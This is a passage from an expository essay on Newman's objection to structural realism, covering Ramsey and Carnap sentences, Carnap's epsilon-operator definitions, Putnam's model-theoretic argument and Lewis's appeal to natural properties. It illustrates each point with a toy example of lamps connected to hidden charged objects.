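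*Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?* (Ketland, 2013) explains how Ketland repaired the claim by requiring a model whose observable part matches the real one. Ketland also shows that the difference disappears if there are finitely many objects in total and the observation language can quantify over all of them. So it does not affect the three lamps, and a real case would require infinitely many objects. The correction matters for stating the theorem properly, but it does not help the structural realist. If anything, it shows that a Ramsey sentence can go beyond its observational consequences in the technical sense without describing what the hidden things are like.

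### Keeping "connected" fixed

Replacing the mixed terms is a more vulnerable assumption, because the framework splits up familiar relations in an odd way. Ketland later gave the example of "part of", which links a thumb to a hand, a blood cell to the thumb and a molecule to the blood cell. Someone who learned the phrase from thumbs and hands would be surprised to hear that it has no settled meaning for molecules.

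Melia and Saatsi (2006) argue in *Ramseyfication and theoretical content* that a structural realist need not replace such terms. *Ramsey equivalence* (2016) discusses their paper and gives examples including "is a part of", "is located in region r" and "has velocity v".

In the lamp example, suppose "connected" keeps its actual meaning, and lamp A, which is lit, and lamp C, which is dark, are each connected only to object 1. Because A is lit, object 1 must be charged, but because C is dark, it must not be. None of the four options for "charged" works, so the Ramsey sentence is false. The only change is that "connected" is now held fixed, since the lamps look the same as before and there are still two hidden objects.

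This is not a freak case. Of the 64 ways in which the lamps could be connected to the hidden objects, only 17 leave any choice of "charged" that works:

- If C is connected to nothing, A and B can each be connected to 1, to 2 or to both, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 ways.
- If C is connected to exactly one hidden object, that object cannot be charged, so A and B must both be connected to the other one. Each may also be connected to C's object. There are four ways to do this for each of the two objects that C could be connected to, so 8 in all.
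- If C is connected to both hidden objects, neither can be charged, and the theory cannot account for the lit lamps.

The Ramsey sentence now rules out the other 47 arrangements, nearly three quarters of the total, so it is a substantial claim about things nobody can see.

Ketland answers with a modified theorem. If the mixed terms stay, the Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that matches the world in both its observational and its mixed relations. He grants that this condition involves facts about unobservable things. But he concludes that the reply achieves little because, of the facts purely about unobservable things, the condition still includes only how many there are and not the relations among them.

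For the lamps, "little" seems too harsh. Suppose that A and B are connected only to object 1, and C only to object 2. Then the only way to make the theory true is for "charged" to apply to object 1 and not to object 2. So if the theory is true, fixing "connected" also fixes which objects "charged" applies to. Ketland's point is clearer if we add to the theory that every charged object orbits an uncharged one. "Orbits" relates hidden objects to each other, so fixing "connected" does not restrict it. We can make the new claim true by letting "orbits" apply only to the pair (1, 2), even if neither object has ever moved. And fixing "connected" settles only which objects "charged" applies to, not what it means. If object 1 is also the warmer of the two, "charged" could just as well mean "warmer than the other hidden object".

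Melia and Saatsi agree that their reply gives the structural realist only a temporary reprieve. *Ramsey equivalence* contains a general theorem that explains why. Whether the words people keep are observational, mixed or of some other kind, the Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that matches the world in what those words apply to and in the number of objects. The only way to avoid the problem entirely is to replace no words, which leaves no Ramsey sentence.

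Holding the meanings of more words fixed also creates a problem for structural realists. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, reports a common complaint that replies to Newman "give up the spirit" of the position. The complaint has some force here, because anyone who knows that a lamp is connected to a hidden object knows an actual relation between them as well as the structure of that relation.

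### Words that people already understood

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), David Lewis divides a theory's vocabulary, as he does the detective story's, into new terms that the theory introduces and old terms that people already understood. The old terms need not be observational. If electricians had talked about connections long before anyone proposed a theory of charge, "connected" would be an old term, and nobody would have to decide whether a connection to a hidden object is observable.

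Lewis's division between old and new terms seems closer to how scientists introduce words, but it leaves open how the old words got their meaning, since some of them were once new. If an earlier theory introduced "mass" through its structure and the observation terms of the day, then the same problem arises for "mass", and treating "mass" as old in a later theory of electrons cannot solve it. At some point people must have given a word its meaning in another way. Setting this question aside is reasonable when defining the terms of one new theory, but it does not answer Newman's question about what people can mean when they talk about the unobserved.

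Lewis also requires more than a Ramsey sentence does. As Ketland notes, Lewis's version contains uniqueness quantifiers, so there must be exactly one way for properties and relations to fit the theory. With "connected" and "charged" both free, the lamp theory fails this test, because there are 25 ways. If "connected" is an old word, and A and B are connected only to object 1 and C only to object 2, the theory passes. But if A and B are connected only to object 1 and C to nothing, it fails again, because object 2 is then not connected to any lamp and the theory fits whether or not we count object 2 as charged. In general, whether the old words are enough depends on how the hidden things are actually related to the others, which nobody can know just from inspecting the theory.

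### Qualities and laws

Besides keeping more words, one could limit what the replaced words may stand for. One suggestion is that they should stand only for natural properties. Melia and Saatsi also consider limiting them to *qualitative* properties, which depend on what an object is like. "Being warm" is qualitative, while "being identical to object 1 or object 7" is not. This limit excludes some arbitrary lists in a perfectly symmetrical world. If the two hidden objects are exact duplicates in matching surroundings, no qualitative property belongs to only one of them.

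But Melia and Saatsi point out that such symmetry is extremely rare. If every object has some quality that nothing else has, then for any list of objects, we can define a qualitative property shared by exactly those objects by joining their unique qualities with "or". Even if the hidden objects in the lamp example are duplicates, the Ramsey sentence is still true, because one of the 25 interpretations does not distinguish between them. On that interpretation, both are charged and connected to A and B, and neither is connected to C.

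Melia and Saatsi prefer to add an operator such as "it is physically necessary that" to the Ramsey sentence. Scientists usually claim more than that two properties happen to go together. They may claim that one depends on the other, or that a law connects them, and an ordinary Ramsey sentence cannot express this. For the lamps, the new sentence would be "There are X and Y such that it is physically necessary that a lamp is lit exactly when it bears Y to something that has X." The same X and Y must now satisfy this condition in every physically possible situation, including those in which other lamps are lit.

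*Ramsey equivalence* proves that the new sentence is still too easy to satisfy, although it sounds much harder to satisfy by accident. In the standard logic for such operators, a property amounts to a list of objects for each possible situation. We can therefore choose one list for the situation in which only A is lit, another for the situation in which all three lamps are lit, and so on, and treat the whole collection as a single property X. We can do the same for Y. The new sentence is then true as long as each possible situation agrees with some model of the theory on the observation words. This requires more than before, because the theory has to fit every possible arrangement of lamps and not only the actual one, but the charges and connections can still be anything.

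Excluding this patchwork requires saying which collections of lists count as real properties. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that Melia and Saatsi's proposal in effect requires them to restrict the range of properties, which they had rejected as a solution. Demopoulos and Friedman had already argued that we cannot pick out the right relations as the ones that enter into laws, because those are exactly the relations we are trying to identify. Combining a restriction on properties with an operator for laws may do better. *Ramsey equivalence* concludes that enough ingenuity can avoid Newman's problem but, more tentatively, that the result is not a plausible account of a theory's structural content.

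### Knowing the structure of the actual relations

On the second of the two readings that Lutz distinguishes, structural knowledge is about the relations that actually hold. In the lamp example, someone with this knowledge would know how the actual charges and connections are arranged, but not which hidden object is which. Of the 256 interpretations, 16 treat objects 1 and 2 exactly alike. The other 240 form 120 pairs whose members differ only by a swap of the two objects, so there are 136 arrangements in total. She would know which of the 136 is the actual one. For example, she might know that one hidden object is charged and connected to both lit lamps, and that the other is uncharged and connected to the dark lamp.

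As Lutz says, this is far from trivial, and structural realists never claimed to know which object is which, so Newman's objection does not harm their position. Ketland agrees that the objection fails if reality comes with its own distinguished relations. He imagines that reality has two basic three-place relations. The claim that they have the same structure as addition and multiplication on the real numbers would then be highly non-trivial.

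As with the four people and their acquaintances, though, nobody can get this knowledge without words that already stand for particular relations. If the theory is true, the lamps narrow the 136 arrangements to 13. Of the 25 interpretations that work, 24 form pairs that each give one arrangement, and the other one treats the hidden objects alike. To narrow the arrangements further, a person would need evidence about which hidden objects are actually charged and what they are connected to, and she could not learn what to look for from the 13 that remain.

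## Carnap's two proposals for defining scientific terms

Rudolf Carnap tried twice to say exactly what the words of science mean. In 1928 he wanted to define them using only the vocabulary of logic. Thirty years later he let observation words keep their ordinary meaning and defined the theoretical words as names for whatever makes the theory true.

### Defining everything by structure

*Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (The Logical Structure of the World) came out in 1928, the same year as Newman's paper. It starts from a person's elementary experiences, which are momentary slices of their whole stream of experience, and one relation among them, recollected similarity (Rs). Roughly, Rs holds between two experiences when the person remembers the earlier one as similar in some respect to the later one. Carnap wanted to define every other scientific concept using only Rs and logic.

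Carnap argued that one person's experiences can be a basis for science, even though they are private, because their structure is not. The content of experience differs from person to person, but people can still agree on their terms if the definitions mention only how experiences are related. He therefore used *purely structural definite descriptions*. A definite description has the form "the so-and-so" and works only if exactly one thing fits it. A purely structural one states only formal conditions. Suppose that one of four people knows the other three, who are strangers to each other. "The one related to all the others" picks her out without saying what she is like, whereas "the one related to exactly one other" fails because it fits three people. Carnap defined the visual field in this way, as the only class of its kind with five dimensions (two for place and three for colour).

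The example still relies on somebody knowing that the relation is acquaintance. Similarly, every definition in the *Aufbau* leads back to Rs, and Carnap wanted to eliminate this last word too. Russell had turned only the words for unperceived things into variables. As Demopoulos and Friedman explain, Carnap's plan was to collect the formal properties that experience shows Rs to have. For example, it never holds in both directions, and it yields exactly one five-dimensional class of the right kind. If Γ(R) says that a relation R has all these properties, the definition is

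Rs = the one relation R such that Γ(R).

The right-hand side no longer mentions experience or similarity, but more than one relation fits it. Suppose a person has three experiences, a, b and c, in that order. The person remembers a as similar to b, and b as similar to c, but does not connect a with c. In extension, Rs is the list (a, b), (b, c). Replacing a with b, b with c, and c with a gives the list (b, c), (c, a). This has the same structure, although the person could not have remembered c while having a, because c had not happened yet. Three experiences can be put in six orders, so six relations have this structure, and the definition does not determine which one is Rs.

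Carnap described the problem himself in section 154. Any one-to-one reshuffling of the basic elements turns Rs into a relation with the same structure, but usually a different relation. The only relations that reshuffling never changes are those that do not distinguish between elements, such as the one that relates every element to every element.

### Founded relations

Carnap's remedy was to count only *founded* relations, which are those that people can experience, or "natural" ones, as opposed to arbitrary lists of pairs. The definition becomes

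Rs = the one founded relation R such that Γ(R).

Carnap could not define "founded", so he proposed adding it to logic as a basic notion. He argued that it does not belong to any particular science, because anyone who builds a system of this kind, on any subject, needs the basic relations to be founded. He called this step only "perhaps permissible" and did not claim to have solved the problem.

Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman, who refused to treat importance as a basic, unanalysable feature of the world. They think it is absurd to call Carnap's new definition purely logical. The example of the three experiences suggests an argument for their view. The six relations have the same structure, so a purely structural condition is true of all six or of none. "Founded" is supposed to be true of Rs and false of the arbitrary lists, so it cannot be a structural condition.

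*Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics* (MacBride 2021) argues that the notion has a legitimate claim to be both logical, in some wider sense, and metaphysical, and that it anticipates Lewis's natural properties.

Even with this notion, the definition might fail. Suppose the three experiences are of musical notes, and that c is a semitone lower than a, which is a semitone lower than b. People can hear this relation, so it should count as founded. Its extension is (c, a), (a, b), which again has the structure of Rs. The real Rs presumably has a much more complicated structure, so such a coincidence is less likely, but it is still logically possible.

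Demopoulos and Friedman ask why Carnap needed a unique relation, since he could have claimed only that *some* relation satisfies Γ. They answer that he counted nearly all of set theory as logic. The weaker claim would then have been a truth of logic, so it could not have expressed anything people learn from experience.

### Splitting a theory in two

By the 1950s Carnap no longer tried to eliminate every word. *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'* (Psillos, 2000) contains a lecture that Carnap gave in Santa Barbara in December 1959. In the lecture, observation words keep their meaning, and the theory has to supply the meaning of the other words. Carnap had presented the Ramsey sentence as his own idea in 1955, but he later found it in his copy of Ramsey's book, in a passage he had underlined.

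The lecture answers a worry of the philosopher Carl Hempel, who pointed out that a theory's postulates do two jobs at once. "A lamp is lit exactly when it is connected to a charged object" helps to explain what "charged" means, but it also makes a claim about lamps. Hempel doubted that anyone could separate the two. Carnap did it by replacing the theory with a pair of sentences:

- The Ramsey sentence: "There are a property X and a relation Y such that a lamp is lit exactly when it bears Y to something that has X."
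- What philosophers now call the *Carnap sentence*: "If there are such an X and Y, then a lamp is lit exactly when it is connected to a charged object."

Together, the Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence are logically equivalent to the original theory. The Ramsey sentence contains all the theory's factual content. To check that the Carnap sentence has none, we can replace its theoretical words with variables: "There are X and Y such that, if anything plays these two roles, X and Y do." If some things play the roles, we can choose them as X and Y, and if nothing does, any choice makes the conditional true. The new sentence is true whatever the world is like, so Carnap treated the Carnap sentence as true by virtue of meaning, like "No bachelor is married."

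Even if the lamps run on batteries and neither hidden object is charged, the Ramsey sentence is still true, and Carnap makes the Carnap sentence true by definition. The theory follows from these two sentences, so it is true as well, although an electrician would call it false. "Charged" therefore cannot mean what the electrician means by it. "Charged" and "connected" must together take their meanings from one of the 25 interpretations that fit.

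### The epsilon operator

The Carnap sentence says that the theoretical terms name things that play the roles, but it does not define any term individually. To define each term, Carnap borrowed the *epsilon operator* of the mathematician David Hilbert. The expression εx Fx stands for something that is F, if anything is, without specifying which. The operator's only axiom is that if anything is F, then εx Fx is F. In Carnap's example, a is defined as εn (n = 1 or n = 2 or n = 3). So a is one of these three numbers, but the question whether a is 1 has no answer. Neither more facts nor more logic would help, because the meaning of a does not specify which of the three it is.

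To apply this to a theory, let t be the ordered list of its theoretical terms and o the list of its observation terms, and write the whole theory as TC(t, o). Carnap's definition is

t = εu TC(u, o).

For the lamps, "charged" is the first item on the list and "connected" is the second. By the axiom, if some u satisfies TC(u, o), then t does too, which is the Carnap sentence. Carnap told his audience that he had found the definition only a few weeks earlier and could still hardly believe it, because everyone believed that observation terms were not enough to define theoretical ones.

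The operator has to choose the list as a whole. Otherwise, it could take "charged" from an interpretation in which only object 1 is charged, and "connected" from one in which lamps A and B are connected only to object 2. The lit lamps would then not be connected to anything charged.

With this definition, "Some hidden object is charged" is true, because it holds in all 25 interpretations. "Object 1 is charged" holds in only 17 of them, so the definition does not settle it, and examining object 1 would not help. Carnap considered this openness an advantage, because physicists can later add postulates that make the term's meaning more specific. For instance, adding "Exactly one hidden object is charged" would reduce the 25 interpretations to 16. Adding "No lamp is connected to an uncharged object" as well would leave two, which differ only in which hidden object is which. But we could instead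 have added "Both hidden objects are charged", which fits the lamps equally well. At least in this example, the new postulates record decisions about how to use "charged", not discoveries about the hidden objects.

David Lewis, who worked closely with Carnap, rejected the arbitrary choice. He held that if a theory fits in more than one way, its theoretical terms name nothing. Psillos reports that Lewis thought both options conceded too much to people who regard a theory as a mere calculating device, but considered naming nothing the lesser evil.

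In pure mathematics the openness seems harmless. *The epsilon-reconstruction of theories and scientific structuralism* (2015) applies Carnap's method to monoids. A monoid is a collection with an operation for combining its members, where grouping makes no difference and one member leaves every other unchanged. The whole numbers form a monoid under addition, with 0 as the member that changes nothing. Strings of letters form another when joined end to end, with the empty string in that role. If "the operation" names the operation of some unspecified monoid, there is no answer to whether order matters, since 2 + 3 equals 3 + 2 but "ab" is not "ba". A mathematician proving something about all monoids can leave that question open, but someone asking whether a particular rock contains radium needs an answer.

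### Friedman's defence

Critics have also applied Newman's argument to the later Carnap. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II* (2013) uses the theorem on Ramsey sentences against Carnap's claim that these sentences express a theory's whole factual content. Psillos objected in 1999 that, without limits on what the variables can stand for, "there are electrons" becomes trivially true.

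Michael Friedman, who had criticized the *Aufbau* with Demopoulos in 1985, later argued in *Carnap on theoretical terms* (2011) and *Carnap's Philosophical Neutrality Between Realism and Instrumentalism* (2012) that Newman's objection is no problem for Carnap's mature view. The objection is a problem for structural realists because they want a position between realism and constructive empiricism, but Carnap was not looking for one. On Friedman's reading, Carnap never supposed that a theory had factual content beyond its fit with observation, so he could accept Newman's conclusion.

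Carnap's choice of domain supports this reading. In a reply to Hempel published in 1963, he wrote that the variables in a Ramsey sentence refer to numbers, classes of numbers and so on, not to atoms or electrons. A point in space-time is four real numbers, and an electromagnetic field is a function that assigns numbers to such points. The Ramsey sentence then means that observable events correspond to some mathematical objects in a prescribed way. This is a factual claim, because the events might not correspond in that way. But in the lamp example, even the number of hidden objects no longer matters, because we can use the numbers 1 and 2 in their place. The Ramsey sentence is true even if there is nothing behind the lamps.

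Friedman argues that theories are still useful on this view, because they connect observations that nobody could otherwise connect. If iron filings move towards a bar, a physicist can infer that the bar is probably magnetized, and can use the theory to predict that moving it may produce a current in a nearby wire. Carnap replaced the question of whether electrons are real with the practical question of whether to use a language that has the word "electron".

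A realist will object that physicists are learning about a world that existed before their theories. Friedman finds this objection powerful and thinks Carnap tried to accommodate it with the epsilon operator, which lets later postulates say more about the "same" entities. He admits that Carnap's brief remarks do not cover cases in which physicists radically revise the old postulates.

This seems a good defence of Carnap's consistency, but it offers little help to anyone who shares Russell's original aim of knowing something about unperceived things. Friedman says that Demopoulos, who continued to criticize Carnap on this point, relies on a realist intuition about what theories claim. Friedman may be right, but anyone who wants to know what is behind the lamps shares that intuition.

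### A name without a way to tell

In *Carnap Sentences and the Newman Problem*, Gogianu asks whether structural realists could use the epsilon operator without accepting that electrons are mathematical objects. The variables would range over whatever there is, and the operator would pick out things that satisfy the theory. She thinks this avoids much of Newman's problem, because an arbitrary set of objects will no longer do.

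But she concludes that the epsilon operator still fails to single out objects. Suppose somebody refers to "the neighbour across the hall with tiny black eyes and greasy hair" without knowing that the neighbour has a twin who lives there too. The description fits both twins, though the speaker thinks it fits only one person. The speaker can discover the mistake by meeting the twins, but physicists cannot always find out whether two unobserved things fit the same description. The epsilon operator is also ambiguous, because it stands for one of the things that fit, as *a* stands for 1, 2 or 3, without specifying which.

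Gogianu's first conclusion is probably too generous. Carnap's operator chooses among interpretations that already satisfy the theory, so it does not make the theory any harder to satisfy. With or without it, there are 25 ways to interpret "charged" and "connected".

The person at the vault monitor could follow Carnap and define "the diamond state" as some state of the machine that fits every answer people have given from the video and is related to the machine's other states as people's beliefs require. If two states meet these conditions, one that tracks the diamond and one that tracks the camera's picture, "the diamond state" names one of them. When a robber tampers with the camera and the two states disagree, the person cannot tell from the definition which one to read.

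## Putnam's argument and Lewis's appeal to natural properties

Carnap accepted that a theory's words name whatever makes the theory true. In two papers and a book between 1977 and 1981, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam started from a similar idea. He argued that if only the theory itself fixes what its words mean, then a theory that passes every possible test cannot be false. Realists think such a theory could be false. For example, physicists might have a theory of electrons that fits every observation anyone will ever make, even though there are no electrons. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) tried to rebut the argument by holding that some properties are better candidates than others for what a word means, whatever anybody says or thinks about them.

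### From consistency to truth

As Demopoulos and Friedman present it, Putnam's argument goes like this:

1. Start with a consistent theory whose observational consequences are all true. Its observation terms keep their meaning, and its theoretical terms do not have one yet.
2. By the completeness theorem, a basic result of modern logic, every consistent theory has a model. Choose one with as many members as the world has objects.
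3. Pair the members of the model with the objects, one to one.
4. Let each theoretical term stand for the objects whose partners it applies to in the model.

Demopoulos and Friedman call this interpretation SAT. It makes the theory true, although nobody has checked what the unobserved objects are like. Anyone who cannot explain why SAT is the wrong interpretation has to accept that the theory is true.

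An interpretation can make a sentence true while assigning bizarre referents to its words. *Dasgupta's Detonation* (Sider 2022) gives the example "All cows are mammals", which is true even if "cow" refers to jelly beans, as long as "mammal" refers to a set that includes every jelly bean.

The third step needs more care than Demopoulos and Friedman give it, because they allow any pairing. If "lit" keeps its meaning, we cannot pair a dot that stands for a lit lamp with the dark lamp. The pairing has to respect the observation terms, and Ketland's correction about empirically correct models applies here too. But with only three lamps and two hidden objects, a suitable pairing is easy to find.

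### What Newman and Putnam hold fixed

Lewis credits Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument. Putnam and Newman both take the objects as given and ask what determines which properties and relations the words stand for. According to Demopoulos and Friedman, Putnam also fixes which sentences are true, whereas Newman fixes the structure, which is a tighter constraint. In the example of the endless row of lamps, adding extra lamps beyond all the numbered ones changed the structure of the row but not which sentences of the observation language were true of it. Newman's argument is formally stronger than Putnam's because it shows that even the exact structure leaves the relations open. Newman argued directly that relations with the required structure exist, so he did not need the completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved only in 1929.

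Newman used the argument against Russell's claim that people know only structure, whereas Putnam used it against the realist view that even an ideal theory might be false. Demopoulos and Friedman allow that the argument may reveal something important about realism in general, but they could not find or construct a clear statement of what that is.

### "Just more theory"

Lewis discusses a more extreme version, in which the observation terms are free as well. He has no objection to the detective who introduces names by telling a story, because the listeners already understand the rest of the story. But suppose people tried to introduce their whole vocabulary at once, so that the right interpretation is simply whichever one makes their total theory true. Lewis calls this view *global descriptivism*. Almost any world contains an interpretation that makes almost any theory true, and usually countless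 such interpretations. (Even here, Putnam seems to exempt the words of logic, and Lewis complains that he does not explain how they got their meaning.)

Putnam argued that we cannot fix what a word refers to by adding a condition, for example that it must refer to whatever causes people to use it, because any such condition is just more theory. Stating the condition means adding a sentence like "'Charged' refers to the property that causes people to say 'charged'," and the words "refers" and "causes" in that sentence need an interpretation too. Even if charge plays no part in anyone's use of the word "charged", we can make the sentence true by letting "causes" stand for some other relation.

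Lewis replied that Putnam had misunderstood what a condition is. An interpretation has to meet the condition itself, not just make a sentence about the condition true. Similarly, a guest obeys a rule requiring hats by wearing a hat, not by deciding that "hat" means "shoe".

A sceptic can ask how the words in Lewis's reply got their meaning, and then ask the same about any further answer he gives. Lewis accepts that nobody can win a debate in which every answer can be challenged this way. But his reply could still be true, and its words could refer to the right things because of the condition it describes.

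Lewis takes another source of doubt more seriously. People may feel that they decide how their language works, so any condition on reference is something they have stipulated. If so, the condition would be one more thing they say or think, and Putnam would be right. Lewis's main lesson from the paradox is that this picture is wrong. What people say and think does not determine what they refer to, or even which conditions determine it.

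### Which properties are eligible

This reply shows at most that a further condition could help. Many philosophers would choose a causal one, but Lewis preferred to treat causal claims as part of the descriptions that people associate with a word, so he needed something else. He took up a suggestion that G. H. Merrill, who was not a realist, had recommended to realists. According to this suggestion, most collections of things are miscellaneous, and only a few have boundaries that follow real similarities and differences. These few are *eligible* to be what words refer to. Lewis had already used this idea in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), where he called the corresponding properties natural.

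Lewis made eligibility a matter of degree, whereas Merrill made it all or nothing. For Lewis, silver things form a more eligible class than metal things, followed by green things and then grue things. Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" applies, roughly, to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Even grue things are far more eligible than a random list of things. Lewis also counts the object made up of his coffee, some ink, a sparrow and his left shoe as eligible, though less so than some other things. A word can refer to something fairly ineligible if there is a good enough reason, as "grue" does. The intended interpretation is the one that best balances eligibility against making people's total theory true.

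The history of physics offers some support for Lewis's appeal to natural properties. Before relativity, people used "mass" in a way that fitted two quantities equally well: rest mass, which is the same for every observer, and relativistic mass, which depends on how fast the object is moving. Lewis cites this example, which comes from the philosopher Hartry Field, as a case where a word refers equally to two things. But Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, points out that physicists now usually mean rest mass by "mass", and that it is natural to say Newton was talking about that all along. If so, something other than Newton's usage determined which quantity he meant, and it could be the greater naturalness of rest mass.

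### The lamps again

The lamp theory says that a lamp is lit exactly when it is connected to a charged object. Lamps A and B are lit, and C is dark. If "charged" and "connected" can mean anything, the theory's Ramsey sentence is true.

Now suppose that the hidden objects have only two natural properties between them: object 1 has an electric charge, and object 2 is magnetic. There are also only two natural relations between lamps and hidden objects. Lamp A is wired to object 1 and lamp C to object 2, while lamp B touches both objects and is not wired to either. If the two words can stand only for natural properties and relations, there are four interpretations left:

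| "Charged" means | "Connected" means | Lamps that would be lit |
|---|---|---|
| having an electric charge | wired to | A |
| having an electric charge | touching | B |
| magnetic | wired to | C |
| magnetic | touching | B |

None of these interpretations matches the two lamps that are actually lit, so the restricted Ramsey sentence is false, even though the theory is consistent and there are enough hidden objects. If B were also wired to object 1, only the first interpretation would fit. The theory would then be true, and "charged" would mean what an electrician means by it. That meaning would depend partly on luck, because if object 1 were also the only magnetic object, "charged" could just as well mean "magnetic".

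Lewis's graded version makes the result less clear. Lewis measures how natural a property is by the length of its shortest definition in perfectly natural terms, and Williams suggests, as a toy measure, counting words such as "and", "or" and "not". In the original arrangement, where B is not wired to anything, we could let "connected" mean "wired to or touching". Lamps A and B are then connected to the charged object and C is not, so the theory is true on an interpretation that uses a single "or". Whether the theory is false therefore depends on how much one "or" counts against an interpretation.

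Natural relations satisfy Newman's first condition, since they can hold between things that nobody perceives. They also satisfy his second condition if only perfectly natural relations count, because logic does not guarantee that one of them produces any given structure. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" does not qualify, because nobody could define alphabets briefly in the terms of fundamental physics. Newman also wanted evidence that some structures do not occur. Sider quotes Lewis as saying that there are only just enough natural properties to describe everything completely without redundancy. If only two natural relations held among Newman's four people, they could produce at most two of the 11 possible structures. But the further we relax the requirement of perfect naturalness, the more relations count, and if we allowed long enough definitions, nearly all the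 arbitrary lists could count again.

*Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* proposes a different ranking, in which relations built from an earlier theory rank below that theory. Newman's alphabet relation would rank low because people could name the events only after they had a map of the world's structure. The proposal is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to know which properties are natural. But the earlier theory must already have words that stand for particular relations, and Newman asked how it could have got them.

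### Natural properties and structural content

A structural realist might hope to use the restricted Ramsey sentence to state a theory's claims about the structure of the world. Psillos objects that picking out the natural relations requires knowledge that goes beyond structure. *Ramsey equivalence* questions this, because the mathematical notion of a group also singles out certain lists of objects, yet seems purely structural. In any case, a restricted Ramsey sentence requires only that *some* natural relations fit the theory, so people could accept it without knowing which ones they are.

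*Ramsey equivalence* argues that the restriction fails for another reason. If the Ramsey sentence captures a theory's structural content, then two theories should have equivalent Ramsey sentences exactly when they have the same structural content. Compare these two theories:

- Something is charged.
- Something is not neutral.

If "neutral" just means "not charged", then "Something is charged" and "Something is not neutral" are the same theory in different words. The first has the restricted Ramsey sentence "There is a natural property that something has", and the second has "There is a natural property that something lacks." These Ramsey sentences are not equivalent, because if mass is the only natural property and everything has it, the first is true and the second is false.

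We could fix this by also admitting any property that people can define from the natural ones, such as lacking mass. But then theories that differ can have equivalent Ramsey sentences. For example, "Everything electric is magnetic" is not trivial, unlike "Everything is charged or not charged". Yet its Ramsey sentence, "There are properties X and Y such that everything with X has Y", is also always true, because X and Y can be the same property. *Ramsey equivalence* considers it very unlikely that any choice of admissible properties avoids both problems. It recommends asking instead whether we can translate each theory into the other so that the two translations undo each other. Translating both "electric" and "magnetic" as "charged" fails this test, because translating back cannot recover the difference.

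This is a serious problem for structural realists, who want a theory's structural content to survive a change of vocabulary. It matters less for Lewis, who wanted to know what words refer to. He can say that "charged" names a natural property and "neutral" names the lack of that property, and that a theory may use both words.

### Why naturalness should count

Newman objected to treating importance as a basic feature of the world because people would have to compare relations while knowing only which things they relate. Lewis's theory requires no such comparison, because natural properties are eligible whether or not people can recognize them. As Sider points out, Lewis also used these properties to explain resemblance, causal powers and laws of nature, so he did not introduce them just to answer Putnam. Carnap's founded relations had a similar role, but he wanted to count them as part of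 logic.

The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta raises a challenge similar to Newman's. We can define "shmatural" properties, which are related to natural ones as grue is to green, and "shmeference", which favours shmatural properties just as reference favours natural ones. If a realist says that reference by its nature favours natural properties, Dasgupta can reply that shmeference by its nature favours shmatural ones. The realist's claim therefore doesn't explain why anyone should care about reference rather than shmeference. Realists think that describing the world in natural terms is objectively better, but Dasgupta argues that they cannot explain why.

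Sider admits that calling shmeference a different subject is not enough. People who became less confident that the next raven would be black with every black raven they saw could also say that this is what *they* mean by "reasonable". He answers with a theory of when a claim is objective. Whether a sweet green-apple cocktail is a martini is not an objective matter, because people could have used "martini" either way for much the same purpose, and neither meaning is more natural than the other. But if there were exactly one lithium atom on Mars, it would be objectively true that there is lithium on Mars, even though people could have used "lithium" to mean all lithium except that atom, because that meaning is much less natural. For the same reason, according to Sider, the shmatural alternatives do not threaten objectivity.

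This defence uses naturalness to explain why naturalness matters, and Dasgupta could define a matching notion of "shmobjectivity". Sider accepts that he may not convince Dasgupta, but he aims to show that a realist can reasonably remain unconvinced, just as people can when they argue with someone who doubts that the external world exists. He seems to succeed in this, but he gives someone who starts out with Newman's view little reason to change it.

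Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, raises a similar question about the standard of eligibility. An imagined theorist, Sensible Sandy, measures how natural a property is by the length of its definition in terms of natural properties. Another, Crazy Cate, uses the same method but starts from a scrambled list of properties. Williams asks why Sandy's standard is the right one for human language. One answer is that her theory better predicts what people refer to, and that no further explanation is needed. Williams also explores the idea that the standard is ultimately a matter of convention, though one convention may be objectively the best.

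### Shoes, string and sealing wax

Lewis expected fundamental physics to discover the perfectly natural properties, which creates a difficulty for ordinary words. Williams has no idea how anyone would define shoes, string or sealing wax in terms of particles, so he doesn't know how natural they are. He considers three ways to change the theory.

We could count some properties from biology, geology and other sciences as perfectly natural. This would shorten many definitions, but "shoe" would still have no obvious definition.

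We could also take "more natural than" as basic instead of measuring definitions. But an interpretation covers many words, and comparing interpretations word by word may not produce an overall ranking. Suppose three interpretations differ only in what they assign to "rock", "tree" and "human". The first could be more natural than the second for two of the words, the second more natural than the third for two, and the third more natural than the first for two. Each interpretation would then be less natural than another for most of the words, so none would be best.

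The last option is to drop the link with natural properties and measure the length of definitions in an ordinary language such as English. "Shoe" then has a very short definition, but it is hard to say why English should set the standard for everyone. If the French used "vert" for a range of colours slightly bluer than green, then on this theory "vert" would presumably mean something closer to "green" than French usage supports. Williams thinks that a carefully refined version of English could overcome several of these problems, and that an arbitrary standard may be acceptable if reference does not have to explain anything.

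Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, doubts that Lewis ever held the theory that causes these problems. In most of his work, Lewis explained language through conventions for using whole sentences. English speakers try to say "it's raining" only when it is raining, and they expect this of each other. No separate convention settles what each word refers to. Naturalness helps to settle the meaning of sentences too long for anyone to use, and to rule out strange interpretations of people's thoughts, such as that Mary, when she orders mushroom soup, wants soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Schwarz thinks *Putnam's Paradox* strengthens a theory Lewis did not accept, whereas Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, treats the paper as part of Lewis's own account.

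The paper partly supports Schwarz, since Lewis writes that it would be better to start with people's thoughts and then explain language. But Lewis adds that this would only move the problem, because someone would still have to explain why Mary's thought is about ordinary soup. Schwarz believes that facts about what people perceive, do and normally want would leave little for naturalness to settle.

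### What a translator could use

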